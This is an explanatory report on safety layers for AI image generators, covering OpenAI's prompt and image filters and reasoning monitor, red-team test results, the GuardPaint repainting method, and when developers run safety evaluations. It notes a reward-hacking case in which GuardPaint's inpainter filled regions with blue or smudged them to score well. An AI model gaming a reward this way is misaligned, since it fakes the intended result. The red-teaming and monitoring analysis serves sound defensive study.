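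A developer can also revise a filter's rules without retraining the generator or testing it again for damage to other subjects, so in principle a change takes days. OpenAI set several rules of this kind when it launched GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025. It allowed pictures of adult public figures, which it had tried to prevent entirely in DALL·E, but let individuals opt out. It also refused requests to imitate living artists, and it barred edits to photorealistic pictures of children until it had reviewed the question. Erasing every person who opts out from the model's weights would be much harder, since multiple removals soon interfere with one another. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, describes the launch as a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach.

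Filters also let a developer apply different rules to different users of the same model. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18. Filters leave the model's abilities intact, whereas erasing "French horn" from Stable Diffusion made it worse at generating nine other kinds of object. A filter for French horns might block a few images of trumpets by mistake, but the developer could correct that by adjusting the filter.

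Developers can also improve a filter separately from any generator. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announced a new classifier for abuse images that vetted organisations can use for free. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that in early internal tests it sent 48% fewer images to reviewers than the existing system, yet found roughly the same number of abusive ones. The share of flagged images that were abusive therefore roughly doubled.

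### How OpenAI's layers work

With GPT-4o, a request first reaches the chat model, which can decline to call the image tool. If it calls the tool, text and image classifiers check the prompt and can stop the request before generation starts. After generation, classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" check the picture. The monitor is a language model that accepts images as well as text and was trained specifically to reason about OpenAI's content policies.

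OpenAI also compares uploaded pictures with known abuse material, using software from the child-safety organisation Thorn. It rejects confirmed matches, reports them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and bans the uploader's account.

OpenAI tested this stack with and without the chat model's refusals. The table gives the share of test conversations that produced no policy-violating output.

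| Source of the prompts | Prompt and output blocking only | With chat refusals as well |
|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Automated red teaming | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% |

On the prompts from human red teamers, chat refusals cut the remaining violations by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%. They made almost no difference on the real-world scenarios, which OpenAI drew from across its safety categories and meant to represent what the system encounters in production. Those scenarios also gave the worst results, although they weren't designed to defeat the system, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Chat refusals also increased the number of wrongly refused requests.

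By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the reasoning monitor had taken over more of the checking. Safety classifiers still refuse some requests before they reach the image system. The monitor then checks all the text and images that go into the generator, and then the picture it produces. For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI screens requests with a language model and also analyses uploaded pictures together with their prompts. An instruction such as "put him behind bars" may be fine for a drawing of a cartoon villain but not for a photograph of a real politician, so a filter that checked only the prompt or only the picture could miss the problem.

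Images that pass every check carry metadata about their origin and, since Images 2.0, an invisible watermark. For Images 2.5, OpenAI adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. These marks can help people recognise a deceptive image after it has spread, but they do not prevent anyone from making or sharing one.

### What each layer caught in Images 2.0

In its adversarial test of Images 2.0, OpenAI also determined which policy-violating images each layer would have caught. Instant mode generates an image immediately, while thinking mode reasons first. Thinking mode produced so few violations at first that OpenAI ran the same prompts through it again to measure recall more accurately, which is why its total is larger. The table splits OpenAI's figures into non-overlapping groups.

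| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of violative images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

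Each layer caught violating images that the other missed. In instant mode, the two layers together missed 27 images. The number missed would have been 156 without the image layer and 87 without the prompt layer.

Two filters work best together when their mistakes are unrelated. In instant mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of violative images and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If these mistakes were unrelated, 0.127 × 0.228 = 2.9% of the images, or about 20, would get past both layers. In fact 27 did, so an image that got past one layer was somewhat more likely than average to get past the other. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56 images, close to the actual 58.

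### Fewer violations, but about the same number of escapes

The share of violative images was 3.3 times lower in thinking mode than in instant mode, which OpenAI attributes to training in safe completion. But the filters missed a 3.2 times larger share of the violative images in thinking mode, which cancelled nearly all of the gain.

The likely reason is that training and filters stop many of the same requests. Suppose that 1,000 adversarial prompts lead to 190 blatant violations and 30 subtle ones, and that the filters catch all of the blatant images but miss 9 of the subtle ones, or 4% of all violations. If training removes four-fifths of the blatant violations and none of the subtle ones, 68 violations remain and the filters still miss 9, which is now 13%. These numbers are invented, but they come close to the real percentages. The prompt layer's recall also fell from 77% to 48%, while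 the image layer's fell only from 87% to 77%. This fits the explanation, because a blatantly worded request is easy for a filter to catch and for a reasoning model to turn into something harmless.

Safe completion still benefits users because more of them would receive a picture instead of a refusal. The filters would have blocked violative images in 21% of attempts in instant mode but only 6% in thinking mode.

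The near-tie could also hide a real difference, because it rests on only 27 and 58 missed images. Even if every image were an independent test, thinking mode's true escape rate could be anywhere from about 40% lower than instant mode's to about 50% higher. The actual range is wider because images from the same prompt aren't independent.

The test has other gaps. OpenAI didn't try thinking mode without safe-completion training, so planning and web search may have contributed to the drop in violations. It also reports recall without saying how many acceptable images the filters would have blocked, and a filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall. The grader is also a model, and although taking the consensus of ten judgements reduces its random errors, a violating image that both the grader and the monitor miss still counts as safe. The prompts were fixed in advance, but a person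 whose request fails can rephrase it and try again. Outside tests of the same products come closer to that situation.

### Images 2.5 by category

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 and the two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, on the same set of adversarial prompts. It sorted the outcomes into safe images, blocked requests, and unsafe images that a user would have seen.

| Category | Sunburst: safe image | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe image shown | Flare: unsafe image shown | Images 2.0: unsafe image shown |
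|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
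| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Sunburst showed a third fewer unsafe images than Images 2.0 overall, but neither this nor any other difference in unsafe images shown was statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes and calculates how often a fair coin would split them so unevenly. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages for sexual content would fit 193 prompts, with four unsafe images from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst. If Sunburst failed on one of the same four prompts, the systems differed on three, all in Sunburst's favour. Three coin tosses come out the same way a quarter of the time, so this apparent fourfold improvement could easily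 be chance. The 2.56% for extremism may be a single image out of 39.

The share of prompts that led to a safe image rose significantly, from 75.2% to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, while the share of blocked requests fell. The new generators may produce fewer violations, the filters may have become more lenient towards requests that would have produced a harmless image, or both. OpenAI's figures don't separate these explanations because it counts every blocked prompt as an "unsafe generation blocked", including requests it refused before generating an image.

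Some categories depend on the filters much more than others. Only 10% of the sexual prompts ended in a safe image, and blocking stopped almost all the rest. Wrongdoing had the highest failure rate. About 22% of the wrongdoing prompts that did not lead to a safe image produced an unsafe one that reached the user, compared with 0.6% for sexual content. A diagram of how to commit a crime is harder to recognise than a nude body because it may look like any other diagram, and its harm depends on what it explains.

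The September figure for Images 2.0, in which 1.64% of prompts led to an unsafe image, isn't comparable with the 0.9% found in the April test, so the two don't show that the system has become worse since its release. In April, OpenAI generated the images first and worked out afterwards what the filters would have caught, whereas in September it recorded the outcome of each prompt. OpenAI had also been revising the filters between the tests, and it doesn't say whether the prompts were the same or whether the September baseline used instant or thinking mode. The September results are more useful for comparing the systems within that test.

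### Pictures that contain dangerous information

A filter that looks for nudity or blood would not stop an accurate diagram of how to make a toxin. The generator can also add technical details that weren't in the prompt, so checking the prompt alone isn't enough. An expert judged a few test images from Images 2.0 accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI then decided to treat the model as if it had "high" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm.

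OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images, and the reasoning monitor applies it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. To test the monitor, OpenAI assembled 772 images in this risk category. It reports that precision and recall were comparable to those of its text filters, but gives neither figure. Separately, more capable reasoning models and human reviewers look for misuse across conversations, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a pattern of it. Changing the generator's weights could not provide this protection, because a single image reveals little about what a user has been trying to do over several weeks.

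For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested biological and cyber capability with question sets adapted from ones written for language models. The model had to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Both versions stayed below the "high" thresholds, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. This seems wise, because the test measured whether the model could solve problems, not whether its pictures would help someone carry out a task, which is what the expert had judged.

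### Repainting instead of blocking

Blocking an image leaves the user with nothing, even if only a small part of it breaks the policy. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) proposes repainting that part during generation. It adds three components to an unmodified generator: an auditor that looks for nudity and violence, an inpainter that redraws part of an image, and a small network that chooses the inpainter's settings.

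The auditor inspects the picture only near the end of denoising, because earlier versions are mostly noise. When it detects a problem, it marks the most suspicious region, and the inpainter produces five alternatives for it. The auditor then scores each alternative $i$:

$$u_i = \max(0,\; S_i - S_0 - 0.01)\;\cdot\;\mathbf{1}[P_i \ge \tau_P]\;\cdot\;\mathbf{1}[F_i \ge \tau_F]\;\cdot\;B_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the safety score of the repaired picture and $S_0$ that of the original. $P_i$ measures visual quality and $F_i$ measures how well the picture matches the prompt. Each factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the score reaches its threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. $B_i$ is the auditor's confidence that the repair has suppressed the unsafe content. Suppose the original has a safety score of 0.30. A repair with a safety score of 0.80 but visible seams gets an overall score of 0. One with a safety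 score of 0.70 that passes both thresholds and has a confidence of 0.9 gets 0.39 × 0.9 = 0.35. The system blends the repair with the highest overall score into the latent, and the generator completes the remaining steps.

If every repair scores 0, generation continues with the original picture. This protects harmless images from bad repairs, but it can also let through an unsafe image that the auditor has flagged, so a product would still need a filter at the end.

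Training the inpainter produced a clear case of a score that improves without the intended result. Dhoot and colleagues first showed it about 2,000 examples of safe repairs. They then rewarded it for reconstructing safe content more accurately than a frozen copy and unsafe content less accurately. In early attempts the inpainter filled the region with plain blue, and later it smudged the image. Both removed the unsafe content without drawing anything sensible in its place. They therefore added a penalty that depends on $d$, the squared difference between the inpainter's prediction and the frozen copy's:

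$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\; d - 0.02)^2$$

Small changes carry no penalty, but a difference of 0.05 carries a penalty of 0.0009, and a difference of 0.10 carries one of 0.0064, about seven times as much. Dhoot and colleagues report that the penalty for smudging became too high and the inpainter learned to paint clothes.

In tests on five sets of adversarial prompts and five generators, GuardPaint lowered the rate of successful violations in every combination, but by very different amounts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one rate fell from 8.25% to 1.94% and another from 7.00% to 1.79%. On SDXL, one fell only from 5.25% to 3.92%, which the paper describes as "near zero". On FLUX.1-dev, a newer flow model, one fell from 8.25% to 6.99% and another from 4.25% to 2.44%. The figures without GuardPaint come from a published benchmark rather than the researchers' own runs, so differences in set-up may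 account for some of the smaller improvements.

The inpainter is always a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which may explain why GuardPaint works best with that model. In flow models, the generator sometimes partly overrode an early repair and left a blurred patch. The auditor also missed 22% of nude images and 11% of violent ones in its own test. A vision-language model had labelled the test images, so these figures measure agreement with another model rather than with people. The method also needs a region to repaint, and Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't detect discriminatory imagery or harmful stereotypes, which may involve the whole scene.

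### Cost, judgement and public weights

Safety training costs a developer money once per model, whereas a filter adds a cost to every request. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported usage of more than 3 billion images a week in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported 4 billion a week, or about 6,600 a second. OpenAI's monitor has to check each image's inputs and the image itself, and blocking a finished image also wastes the computation used to make it. OpenAI hasn't published what this costs. Checks also take time, and the delay matters more as generators get faster. Images 2.6 can finish a low-quality image in six seconds.

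GuardPaint adds little time to harmless requests because they need only the auditor. On one professional graphics card, a repair takes 7 to 8 seconds per inspected step on Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev. Dhoot and colleagues recommend inspecting the last two steps, so repairing both would add about 40 seconds on FLUX.1-dev.

A stack of filters also depends on how accurate each filter is. For GPT-4o, OpenAI built a classifier that decides whether an uploaded photograph shows an adult or a child, and tested it on nearly 4,000 images. It found 97% of the photorealistic children, but a fifth of the images it labelled as children showed something else, and it recognised only 78% of the adults. OpenAI deliberately set it to label doubtful cases as children, which is reasonable for this purpose but makes the system more likely to block edits to photographs of young-looking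 adults. A gap in a filter's coverage also affects everyone who uses the service. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, for example, detectors of unsafe scenes missed most of the images that contained offensive words.

Filters offer no protection once the weights are public, and neither does GuardPaint, because it leaves the generator unchanged. Even a company that keeps its weights private depends on nobody stealing or leaking them. In the test of Images 2.0, safe-completion training made little difference to how many violative images would have reached users, but it would matter much more wherever the model ran without the safety stack.

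## Whether safety work should run alongside base-model development or follow it

A generator changes many times before release, so a developer has to decide when to apply the methods described so far. Safety staff can work alongside the team training the base model, from the choice of data onwards, or they can wait for a finished model, make it safe, and then judge whether it is ready to release.

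The argument for doing safety work alongside base-model development is mostly about cost. Before a training run, a developer can drop a category of pictures, rewrite captions or change the mixture (the share of each kind of data) fairly cheaply. Afterwards, the same change requires another full training run. For example, if captions mention nudity whenever a picture contains it, the model can learn to keep nudity for prompts that ask for it, but if they only say "a woman on a beach", an innocent prompt may produce it. *Imagen 3* (2024), a report on one of Google's earlier image generators, describes how Google filtered out unsafe captions, used its Gemini models to write additional ones, and gave less weight to similar pictures. Some evidence also suggests that late changes work less well. Rajan and colleagues found that more restricted concepts survived when they separated those concepts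 after training instead of from the start.

The argument for waiting is that early safety work may be wasted. Safety training fitted to one checkpoint may not suit the next, and later training can undo it, as harmless fine-tuning undid much of the effect of filtering in *No Safe Dose*. Waiting also helps to keep judgement independent, because someone who has spent a year choosing the training data has a stake in finding that those choices worked.

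In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) describe a more general version of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma. People understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, but by then they have less power to shape it. The paper's answer is to test at several points. Tests during training can influence the model most, but they require measures that predict harm from an unfinished system.

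Much of the disagreement goes away if safety work is separated from the final judgement of the model's safety. Developers can start the work early to save money, then have other people judge the model once it has stopped changing, so that the judgement is independent. A large company can afford both, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes such an arrangement.

### How Google DeepMind divides the work

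The process starts with a content policy and a set of aims. The main aim is for the model to do what the user asks, because a generator that refused everything would never break the policy but be useless. Google uses the same policy framework for its video generator Veo as for its other generative models.

During training, modellers can regularly run what Google calls development evaluations, in which an automated classifier checks the model's outputs for policy violations. The quick feedback lets them compare checkpoints and see which change increased violations. In tests for violence, hate and sexualised content, with the recommended filters on, Imagen 3's outputs violated the policy about as often as Imagen 2's, or less often.

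Red teaming also takes place throughout development. Specialist staff and recruited participants look for failures that existing tests miss, and their findings influence what later tests cover. OpenAI has turned such findings into tests that it can repeat with little effort. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives DALL·E 3 as an example. Red teamers found gaps in how it handled misleading, sexual and self-harm images, and OpenAI used GPT-4 to write more prompts based on theirs.

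A group outside the development team then runs assurance evaluations to inform the release decision. According to *Gemini* (2023), this usually happens at the end of a key milestone or training run. The group doesn't share its prompts with the developers and reports only high-level findings. The developers might learn that the model handles hateful edits of photographs badly, but not which requests failed.

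Finally, the Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts, reviews the results. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes the Council as the governance body that makes release decisions and shapes safety strategy. The Council can also ask for new research. Its reviews of early multimodal models revealed a need for better ways to measure bias, and Weidinger and colleagues report that this led to new tests. Teams that build the model into a product run further evaluations.

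The assurance group and the Council are independent of the model developers but not of the company. For *Imagen 3*, Google also paid outside groups, who designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently, though Google DeepMind's experts were available to discuss methods and findings. Google's report on Veo 3 lists four forms of evaluation but does not describe one of them, external evaluation. The shorter model card mentions external red teamers.

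### Did the separate testers find anything different?

Google rarely publishes results from both its development and assurance groups for the same generator. *Imagen 3* is a partial exception, because it reports figures from both on how the model depicts people. The development test used general prompts that ask for people, while the assurance test used 100 images for each of 140 professions.

| Share of people depicted | Development: Imagen 2 | Development: Imagen 3 | Assurance: Imagen 2 | Assurance: Imagen 3 |
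|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest skin tones | 69% | 64% | 71% | 59% |
| Perceived as women | 33% | 38% | 30% | 36% |
| Perceived as young | 56% | 58% | about 73% | about 69% |

The assurance figures for age combine separate results for perceived women and men. The two tests also use different age cutoffs for "young", 30 and 35.

Both tests show an improvement on skin tone and gender, slightly larger in the assurance test. If the modellers had merely tuned Imagen 3 to their own prompts, the improvement should have been smaller in the assurance test, whose prompts they had never seen. On age, the people in the images became slightly younger in the development test and slightly older in the assurance test, perhaps because the tests used different prompts and age limits. A company with only one set of figures would therefore have reached a conclusion about age that the other set contradicted.

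*Imagen 3* gives no assurance figures for content policy violations, where a comparison would be most useful. It reports only that total violations fell compared with Imagen 2 and that every policy area either improved or stayed within the margin of error.

### Why the test prompts stay secret

Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons for withholding test prompts. The first is contamination, since prompts can end up in the training data and the model then does well on them without becoming safer in general. The second is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

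A score can mislead even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints that all produce violative images for 5% of adversarial prompts, and it tests each on 400 such prompts. By chance, most of the scores will fall between about 3% and 7%. If the chance errors are independent, the lowest score will be about 3% on average. A team that releases the checkpoint with that score will believe it has cut violations by two-fifths, although the true rate is still 5%. A second set of prompts, not used to choose the checkpoint, should give a figure close to 5%.

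Modellers who can't see the failed prompts have to guess what went wrong. This can waste weeks, but it can also be useful, because they have to write new prompts for the whole problem area and are less likely to patch a handful of cases. Even if they see only summaries, modellers will gradually adapt to the assurance group's test if the group reports after every round that, for example, sexual content has improved and violence has not.

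Developers can address this problem by replacing the prompts from time to time, but this makes it harder to tell whether a new model is safer than the last one. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) acknowledges that constantly changing datasets make strict comparisons between model families difficult. A developer probably needs a fixed set of prompts to detect deterioration and a fresh set to detect overfitting.

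### What a generator inherits from its parent

Google's current image generators descend from language models, so some of the decisions that affect their safety come before anyone starts work on images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists six safety measures:

- removing unsuitable material from the training data
- conditional pre-training
- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers
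- reinforcement learning, with feedback from people and from "critics"
- written policies and aims for the model's behaviour
- filters and other safeguards in the finished product

Google DeepMind doesn't define conditional pre-training, but the term usually means labeling training examples, for instance as harmful, so that the model learns to tell them apart and can later produce only acceptable outputs. A "critic" is usually another model that scores outputs. The list covers steps from data collection to the finished product, so Google does some safety work both during and after base training.

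The image generator's model card refers readers to Gemini 3 Flash, the model Google built it on, for details of its training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) then refers them to Gemini 3 Pro. Only the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the filtering, which removes pornographic and violent content and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse imagery. An image team that wanted a stricter filter in early 2026 would have had to ask for it before Gemini 3 Pro was trained, in 2025 or earlier. For a generator like this, doing safety work alongside base-model development means working with the people who train a language model.

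Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) repeat, word for word, the six safety measures that the company lists for Gemini 3 Pro, which can only output text. The cards don't show how much of this work Google repeats for images. It may have gone through every step again for each generator, or it may have relied mostly on the parent model's training.

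The difference matters because a parent model that only writes text has no record of handling requests for images. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored better than its predecessor on automated safety tests, by 3.1 percentage points for text requests and 2.3 for requests that included an image. Those tests cover written answers, and the three image model cards contain no safety figures for generated images. The cards do give detailed quality results, including results on "regression sets" of popular requests, which check whether a new generator does worse than earlier ones. On one of these sets, Google DeepMind reports a rating of 1128 for Gemini 3 Pro Image and 1086 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Google may well run similar checks for safety, but it doesn't publish them.

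Developers also reuse a base model's severe-risk assessment for models built on it. For Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google DeepMind cites its assessment that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels. This is reasonable for risks that depend on what a model knows, but less convincing for risks that depend on what it can draw, such as accurate technical diagrams. An expert's review of images from ChatGPT Images 2.0 led OpenAI to adopt a stricter classification.

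### When a new version does worse

When a developer trains a new model from scratch, no safety training carries over in the weights. Google DeepMind states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of any earlier model. The company could reuse the data, policies and tests from Gemini 2.5, but had to train the safety behaviour again. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, violations fell by 10.4 percentage points on text requests and rose by 3.1 points on requests that included an image. Staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that nearly all the regressions were either false alarms or not egregious.

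Smaller updates can also make safety slightly worse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, from August 2026, reports that violations on text requests rose 1.17 points from version 3.6, and describes the two models as similar overall. A change this small may be noise. If the true rates were 3% and 4%, a developer would need more than 5,000 prompts per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

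New versions also arrive quickly. The cards for Google DeepMind's last four image generators, listed in its *Model cards* index, are dated November 2025 and February, June and October 2026. A team that starts safety work only after the generator is finished has to fit that work into three or four months or delay the release.

### Why an adapter can stop working

An adapter adds a correction $\Delta$ to a layer's weights $w$, so the layer's response to an input $x$ becomes

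$$(w + \Delta)\cdot x$$

An adapter's correction suits the inputs that its layer received when the developer trained the adapter. Further training of the base model can change those inputs, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

For example, a layer might have weights (2, 1). An unsafe request reaches it as (1, 0) and produces a response of 2, and a harmless request reaches it as (0, 1) and produces a response of 1. The safety team trains a correction of (−2, 0) to the weights, which lowers the response to the unsafe request to 0 and leaves the response to the harmless one at 1, as intended.

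The base team then continues training, and earlier layers begin to encode the unsafe request as (0.6, 0.8) and the harmless one as (0.8, −0.6). Without the adapter, the responses are still 2 and 1, so the base model seems unchanged. With the old adapter, the unsafe response is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and the harmless one is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Two-fifths of the unsafe response has returned, and the harmless request no longer works properly.

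Brief further training may change a base model only slightly, and adapters made for one model often work tolerably on closely related models. But if the new base model's layers differ in size, as SDXL's do from Stable Diffusion 1.5's, the old adapter won't load.

### An invented example with three checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves checkpoints in March, June and September. The June checkpoint has had more training than the March one, and the September checkpoint is a distilled version of June's that can also edit uploaded photographs. In March the safety team trains an adapter and writes a regression test of 500 adversarial text prompts. The team sets the limit for release at 5% policy-violating images. All figures are invented.

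| Checkpoint and test | No adapter | March adapter | Adapter retrained for this checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, text prompts | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| June, text prompts | 22% | 9% | 3% |
| September, text prompts | 18% | 12% | 4% |
| September, edits of photographs | 35% | 33% | 15% |

The June regression test shows that the March adapter no longer meets the limit, and retraining fixes the problem. The rise from 3% to 4% between June and September means little, because it is only five more images out of 500.

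The last row shows the dangerous case. After retraining, the September model passes the old test, yet 15% of the edits still break the policy, and nobody would know without a test for editing. The old test misses this failure because red teamers collected its prompts in March, before the editing feature was added in September.

A team that had waited until September would have trained one adapter instead of three and ended up with the same 4% and 15%. But if the best fix for the edits was in the training data, that team would have been too late to use it. The team that started in March threw away two adapters but kept its tests, and could have warned the base team in June that the coming editing feature had no safety data. In this example, it makes sense to write tests and influence the data early, and to leave most of the safety fine-tuning until the weights have nearly stopped changing.

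Distillation is the step with some real evidence, and that evidence is mixed. Patel and colleagues found that one distilled generator produced more nudity than the model it came from. Black Forest Labs reports that its small distilled FLUX.2 [klein] models had the fewest vulnerabilities of its five FLUX.2 models with public weights. The company tested its models before and after distillation and adjusted its safety work in response, so the result reflects that work as well as distillation. Smaller models may also be worse at drawing what the testers asked for.

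### Repeated outside tests at Black Forest Labs

A company that publishes its weights can't withdraw them later, so it has to find problems before release. Black Forest Labs says it filtered the training data for FLUX.2 [dev], fine-tuned the model for safety, had outsiders test checkpoints, and used their findings for more safety fine-tuning. An outside firm then tested the proposed release checkpoint on about 2,800 prompts before the company approved the release. The tests focused on nonconsensual sexual images of real people and on child sexual abuse material, and they covered both text prompts and inputs with one or more uploaded pictures.

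The firm, Cinder, tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints of all five models with nearly 4,000 prompts in total. People rather than classifiers judged the outputs. They also recorded how a model had avoided a violation, for instance by ignoring part of the prompt or cropping the picture, and Black Forest Labs used this information to refine the fine-tuning. If testing had started only at the end, testers could have recorded the same information, but the company would have had less chance to use it.

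Black Forest Labs reports that its fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints, which means that 2 to 23 of every 100 previously successful attempts would still work. The company also claims less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular models with public weights. It plots violation rates only relative to the worst model, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell how often any of the models failed.

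The comparison probably also favors FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs had trained it using Cinder's feedback on earlier checkpoints, whereas the other developers had received no such feedback. If Cinder used similar prompts throughout, the final test partly measured how well FLUX.2 had learned from the earlier tests. Google's rule of withholding prompts is meant to prevent this, and Black Forest Labs doesn't say whether it had a similar rule. A test by a second firm, using its own prompts, could have shown whether FLUX.2 had this advantage.

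Still, this is the most detailed public account of safety fine-tuning done while the image model was changing, and the outside testing adds independent evidence that internal testing cannot provide. The outside tests did not cover further training of the downloaded weights by users.

### Releasing an editing feature

A developer that isn't sure how to make a new feature safe can release the model with that feature switched off, which gives safety staff more time even when they start late. Gemini Omni Flash, a video model that Google released in May 2026, can change what people say in an uploaded clip. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*, the company is restricting this ability while it works out how to offer it responsibly.

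The social network X restricted image editing by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had misused it. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photographs of other people, and it produced sexualised pictures of women and, in some cases, children. On 9 January 2026, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The European Commission opened its own proceedings later that month.

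CNN reported in January 2026 that, in the weeks before the scandal, three members of xAI's already small safety team had announced they were leaving. The timing doesn't establish that their departures contributed to it.

The case fits either view. Safety staff working alongside the developers might have asked for data or training that made such edits less likely. Independent testers with the power to stop a release could have tried the feature briefly and refused to approve it. The measures X announced were restrictions on the feature, which it could have imposed before launch without changing the base model. The failure is therefore better evidence about the decision to release than about when safety training should begin.

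### What the law allows developers to test

Child sexual abuse material is the category where testing matters most and is hardest to do. In the UK, as in many other countries, making or possessing such images is a crime even if they are computer-generated, so a tester who produces one may be breaking the law. Developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the model generates nudity at all. Friedrich and colleagues left illegal material out of their experiment. Black Forest Labs had labellers use age, nudity and other features to identify outputs that were potential abuse material, but doesn't describe the legal arrangements for these tests.

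In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, test whether a model can produce abuse images. This would help both approaches, because developers could check early checkpoints while changes are still easy to make, and an outside organisation could check the final one.

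*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU law took effect on 27 July 2026 and that its bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026. A fixed date favours developers who have already built tests and filters into their process. A company that discovers a serious weakness in November can add filters before the bans apply, but it can't retrain a base model in time.

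### What companies don't publish

Google DeepMind and Black Forest Labs describe their procedures but not how they work in practice. In their model cards and reports, they don't disclose how many safety staff they had, when those staff joined a project, or how long they had between the last change to the weights and the release. Google DeepMind mentions that Gemini 3 Pro met its launch thresholds for child safety but doesn't give their values. It isn't clear whether the assurance group can block a release or only advise the Council, or how often the Council has delayed or rejected a model. If the Council has never rejected one, the models might have been excellent, or the Council might have little real power.

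The model cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image and its successors list assurance evaluations, but the May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash does not. Google DeepMind says the list is incomplete and that red teamers from outside the development team tested the model. For FLUX.2, the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no training code, research paper or list of data sources. Without these, outsiders can't repeat the safety training to see which stage made the difference.

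A controlled experiment could settle the technical part of the dispute. Researchers could train several copies of a small generator, each with the same safety budget. For half of the copies, they would spend the budget throughout training, on data, captions and each checkpoint. For the rest, they would spend it all on the finished model. A separate group would then test every copy with prompts the researchers had not seen, once directly after safety training and again after the copies were distilled and given an editing feature. Friedrich and colleagues trained seven generators from scratch for a comparison of similar size, so this is feasible outside the largest companies.

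Companies could use records they already hold to help answer whether the judges should be independent of the modellers. If violation rates are regularly much higher in assurance tests than in development tests, the modellers' own figures are too optimistic and separate judges are worth their cost. If the two usually agree, a small company could reasonably spend the money on earlier safety work instead. Companies could also check at which stage staff found each serious problem and what it cost to fix. Problems that surfaced late and required a new training run would support starting early, whereas early fixes that later checkpoints made useless would support waiting.

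## Whether methods for images carry over to video

Video generators remove noise from a latent, as image generators do, but the latent also spans time. Developers can therefore use the same kinds of safety methods, from filtering training data to running classifiers on the output. But researchers developed most of these methods on still images, and a video can cause harms that a still image can't.

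In video, some of the harm comes from an action, such as a stabbing or a mocking gesture, and single frames of it may look innocent. Speech and other sounds add content that no frame shows. A clip can also make a real person appear to move and to talk in an imitation of their voice.

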